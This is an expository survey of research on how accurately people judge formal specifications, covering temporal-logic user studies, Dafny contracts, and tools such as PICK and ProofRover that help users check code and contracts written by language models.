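Most of these experiments use temporal logic, which describes behaviour over time with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people maps from a simple game of capture the flag, each with a specification that restricted the blue team's moves. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could meet it.

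Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so always answering that they did would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were mostly right about specifications that guaranteed a win and mostly wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people found one winning plan and stopped looking. Someone who approves r² ≤ x because it accepts 2 for 8 makes the same mistake.

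Experience with formal methods helped a little, but the 13 experienced participants were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Replacing the symbols with English made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English version.

In a follow-up, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024, *STL*) asked 55 people only whether the specification guaranteed a win. Accuracy was 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Some participants had to draw routes before answering, either three winning routes to approve a specification or one losing route to reject it. Accuracy was 62% for those who drew nothing, 66% for those who drew routes, and 67% for those who drew routes and were told by the software whether the routes met the specification.

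These differences were not significant, but the main comparison included only 45 people and could have missed a modest benefit. The exercise may also have reinforced the bad habit, since finding three winning routes doesn't rule out a losing one.

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested people who had already studied or used temporal logic, mostly on very short formulas. The table gives the share of wrong answers on three tasks: deciding whether a sequence of events satisfies a formula, translating a formula into English, and translating English into a formula.

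| Group | Judge one sequence | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 3% | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 14% | 24% | 47% |

The rates for judging sequences are the paper's error counts divided by the number of answers. They may be slightly low because the counts include only errors that Greenman and colleagues could classify.

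The students worked in Electrum, which adds temporal logic to the modelling language Alloy and uses English words for its operators. These words may have misled them. "Red until Green" requires the green light to come on eventually, but half of the 2021 students thought it allowed the red light to stay on forever. When writing formulas, people most often left out "always", without which "if Red then Blue" applies only to the first moment.

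These error rates may not carry over to Dafny, whose contracts have no "until" and look more like ordinary code, but the tendency to approve probably will. Siu and colleagues report that earlier research found the same tendency among people reading Z, a specification language based on set theory. People also labelled some weak Dafny contracts in the DafnySynthesis collection "strong".

### Judging cases instead of formulas

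*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) assumes that people who can't read a formula may still recognise the behaviour they want. For example, the user of a delivery robot labels its runs as acceptable or not, and a tool discards every formula inconsistent with the labels.

Prasad and colleagues show why this can be easier. They asked GPT-5 for a regular expression, which is a pattern that accepts some strings and rejects others, to check dates written as day-month-year:

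```
^(0[1-9]|1[0-2])-(0[1-9]|[12][0-9]|3[01])-(\d{4})$
```

The pattern wrongly puts the month first, although it looks reasonable. The mistake is easy to see from examples, because the pattern accepts 12-31-2026 and rejects 31-12-2026. GPT-5's second attempt is several times as long and accepts "05" as a complete date.

Their tool, PICK, turns the choice of a formula into a series of such cases:

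1. A model writes several candidate formulas, usually about four.
2. PICK finds cases that some candidates accept and others reject, and shows the user two at a time.
3. The user accepts or rejects each case, or answers "unsure".
4. PICK drops a candidate once it has disagreed with the user twice, and repeats the process until at most one is left.

In their example about file paths, four answers were enough to choose among four candidate formulas. If a user's answers rule out every candidate, either the model never wrote a suitable formula or the answers were inconsistent.

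Prasad and colleagues compared judging cases with inspecting the candidate specifications directly. Users who judged cases were significantly more accurate for regular expressions and access-control policies. For temporal logic, novices using PICK matched people with training. With TiCoder, which prompts users about tests in a similar way, 15 professional developers judged code correctly about twice as often.

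This is fairly good evidence that people approve examples more reliably than formulas, at least for small cases that a tool has chosen well. The choice matters, because Hurley and colleagues found no clear benefit when people made up their own examples.

Neither PICK nor TiCoder compared examples with Dafny contracts. PICK also needs a language in which a computer can always decide whether two formulas mean the same thing. No tool can do this for all Dafny contracts, though a solver can often find a difference. Approving a few cases only chooses among the available candidates, so the chosen formula may still be wrong about a case that nobody saw.

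### Asking better questions about a contract

A tool can test a contract with examples even if there are no other candidates. Lahiri's symbolic tests check whether the contract accepts the expected output and rejects altered outputs. The user has to trust the examples, so it is safer to write them before seeing what the model's code returns.

The user can also try to prove a consequence that the contract ought to have. The integer square root of k², for example, should be k:

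```
method PerfectSquare(k: int)
  requires k >= 0
{
  var r := Isqrt(k * k);
  assert r == k;
}
```

The assertion is true under the full contract, although Dafny may need a hint to prove it. It can't be proved from r² ≤ x alone, because that condition also allows r = 0. A consequence like this covers infinitely many inputs, unlike an example.

The consequence has to differ between the likely readings, though. "Remove duplicates" could mean keeping one copy of each number or dropping every number that repeats. Both readings leave a list without repeats unchanged, so proving that property would not show which reading the contract expresses. If the user wants to drop every repeated number, a list in which every number occurs twice should give an empty list. A contract that keeps one copy of each number fails this check.

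Another way is to show the user a program that the contract allows but the user may not want. DafnyCert's certificates of weakness provide such programs. For r² ≤ x, it could be the program that always returns 0. The user can then decide whether 0 is an acceptable answer for 8 without using formal logic. Showing such a program also counters the habit of looking only for confirming cases. If the user doesn't mind which answer the program gives, the contract can stay as it is.

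### When the code and the contract agree

A tool can also compare several descriptions of the same program. Clover, which Sun and colleagues published in 2024, was an early example. A model wrote the code, an English comment and a formal contract, and Clover checked whether they agreed.

ProofRover, the tool presented in *Assured Automatic Programming via Large Language Models* (Mirchev, Costea and colleagues, 2024), also repairs the disagreements. It works with code, a contract and tests, but not comments. It keeps the facts that the versions share and changes the others until Dafny can prove that everything agrees.

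In one example, a method was meant to find the position of the first odd number in an array. The model's code returned −1 if the array had no odd number, but its contract required the result to always be the position of an odd number. ProofRover repaired the contract so that its conditions apply only when the result is a valid position.

The code then met the new contract, but so would a method that always returns −1. A trusted test requiring a valid position for [2,3,4] shows that the contract is too weak. A second test, on [2,2,4], can specify what to return when there are no odd numbers, which the original request did not.

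The measurements show the same weakness. On 60 programs that didn't meet their contracts, ProofRover made code and contract agree 37% of the time, compared with 29% for a simpler repair method. The repaired contracts were hardly any stronger, rejecting 51% of changed outputs, up from 48% before the repair.

In a separate set of 253 programs, the code and contract agreed with each other but not with the tests. ProofRover repaired 30% of these, and the share of changed outputs that were rejected rose from 27% to 88%. The changed outputs may have come from the same tests, which would inflate the 88%, but the tests clearly provided information that agreement between code and contract did not.

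Agreement between code and contract is also weak evidence that they are right when one model writes both from the same sentence. Suppose a request has two readings and the model picks the wrong one 20% of the time. If it chose independently for the code and the contract, both would be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4%, so about 6% of the pairs that agreed would be wrong. If it always chose the same reading for both, every pair would agree and 20% would be wrong, so checking for agreement would catch none of the errors.

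Real models probably fall in between. The same wording and training affect both the code and the contract, and a model that sees its own code while writing the contract can also carry a mistake over from it. Using a different model helps only if it tends to misread different requests. Prasad and colleagues warn that a model may share a misconception with its user, in which case asking a model for a second opinion doesn't help.

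A shared misreading can also keep a tool from showing the user the case that would reveal it. If every candidate for "remove duplicates" keeps one copy of each number, they all turn [1,2,3,2,4] into [1,2,3,4], and a tool that shows only disagreements will never show this case. Prasad and colleagues suggest adding candidates based on known human mistakes. The user could also ask to see a few cases on which all the candidates agree.

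### Translating the contract back into English

Once code and contract agree, ProofRover translates the result back into English for the developer. Mirchev and colleagues gave these summaries to models, which wrote more code that compiled and verified than they did when given the original requests. This shows that the summaries contain useful detail, but not that a person would notice a mistake in one. A clear summary of the wrong contract would also help a model write the wrong program.

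Translating a specification into plain language can also hide a fault. A model might describe r² ≤ x as "the result is the integer square root of x", which is probably what the author meant but not what the contract requires. The translator should therefore see only the contract and its definitions, without the original request or a function name that reveals the purpose. A better translation is "the result is any whole number whose square is at most x", because the word "any" shows the reader that the contract also allows numbers smaller than the integer square root.

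Even an accurate English translation of a contract may not be enough, since English wording didn't make participants in the capture-the-flag experiment more accurate. The translation would probably work better with an example of surprising behavior that the contract allows.

### Fewer statements to trust

A user of a verified program needs to read only the contracts of the functions they will call, every definition those contracts use, and any assumptions about the program's surroundings, such as the network. The verifier checks the loop invariants, the proof hints and the contracts of internal helper functions. This lets the user skip one or two lines of invariants for the integer square root and about 50 for Spiwack's solver.

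Keeping these statements in a separate file makes them easier to find and protects them from changes while a model works on the proof. But a short contract can still depend on long definitions.

Lahiri argues that one well-chosen class invariant can replace hundreds of contracts on individual functions. For a bank account, the invariant could be that the balance never falls below zero, and the user could check this once instead of looking for it in every method. But a `withdraw` method that does nothing would also preserve this invariant, so methods whose results matter still need their own contracts.

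There is less evidence that shortening an individual statement helps. Siu and colleagues used specifications of 17 to 49 symbols and found that errors increased slightly with length, but not significantly. The clearer benefit comes from having few statements, because the user then has time to test each one. A person can judge five well-chosen cases for each of ten contracts in one sitting, but not for each of a thousand.
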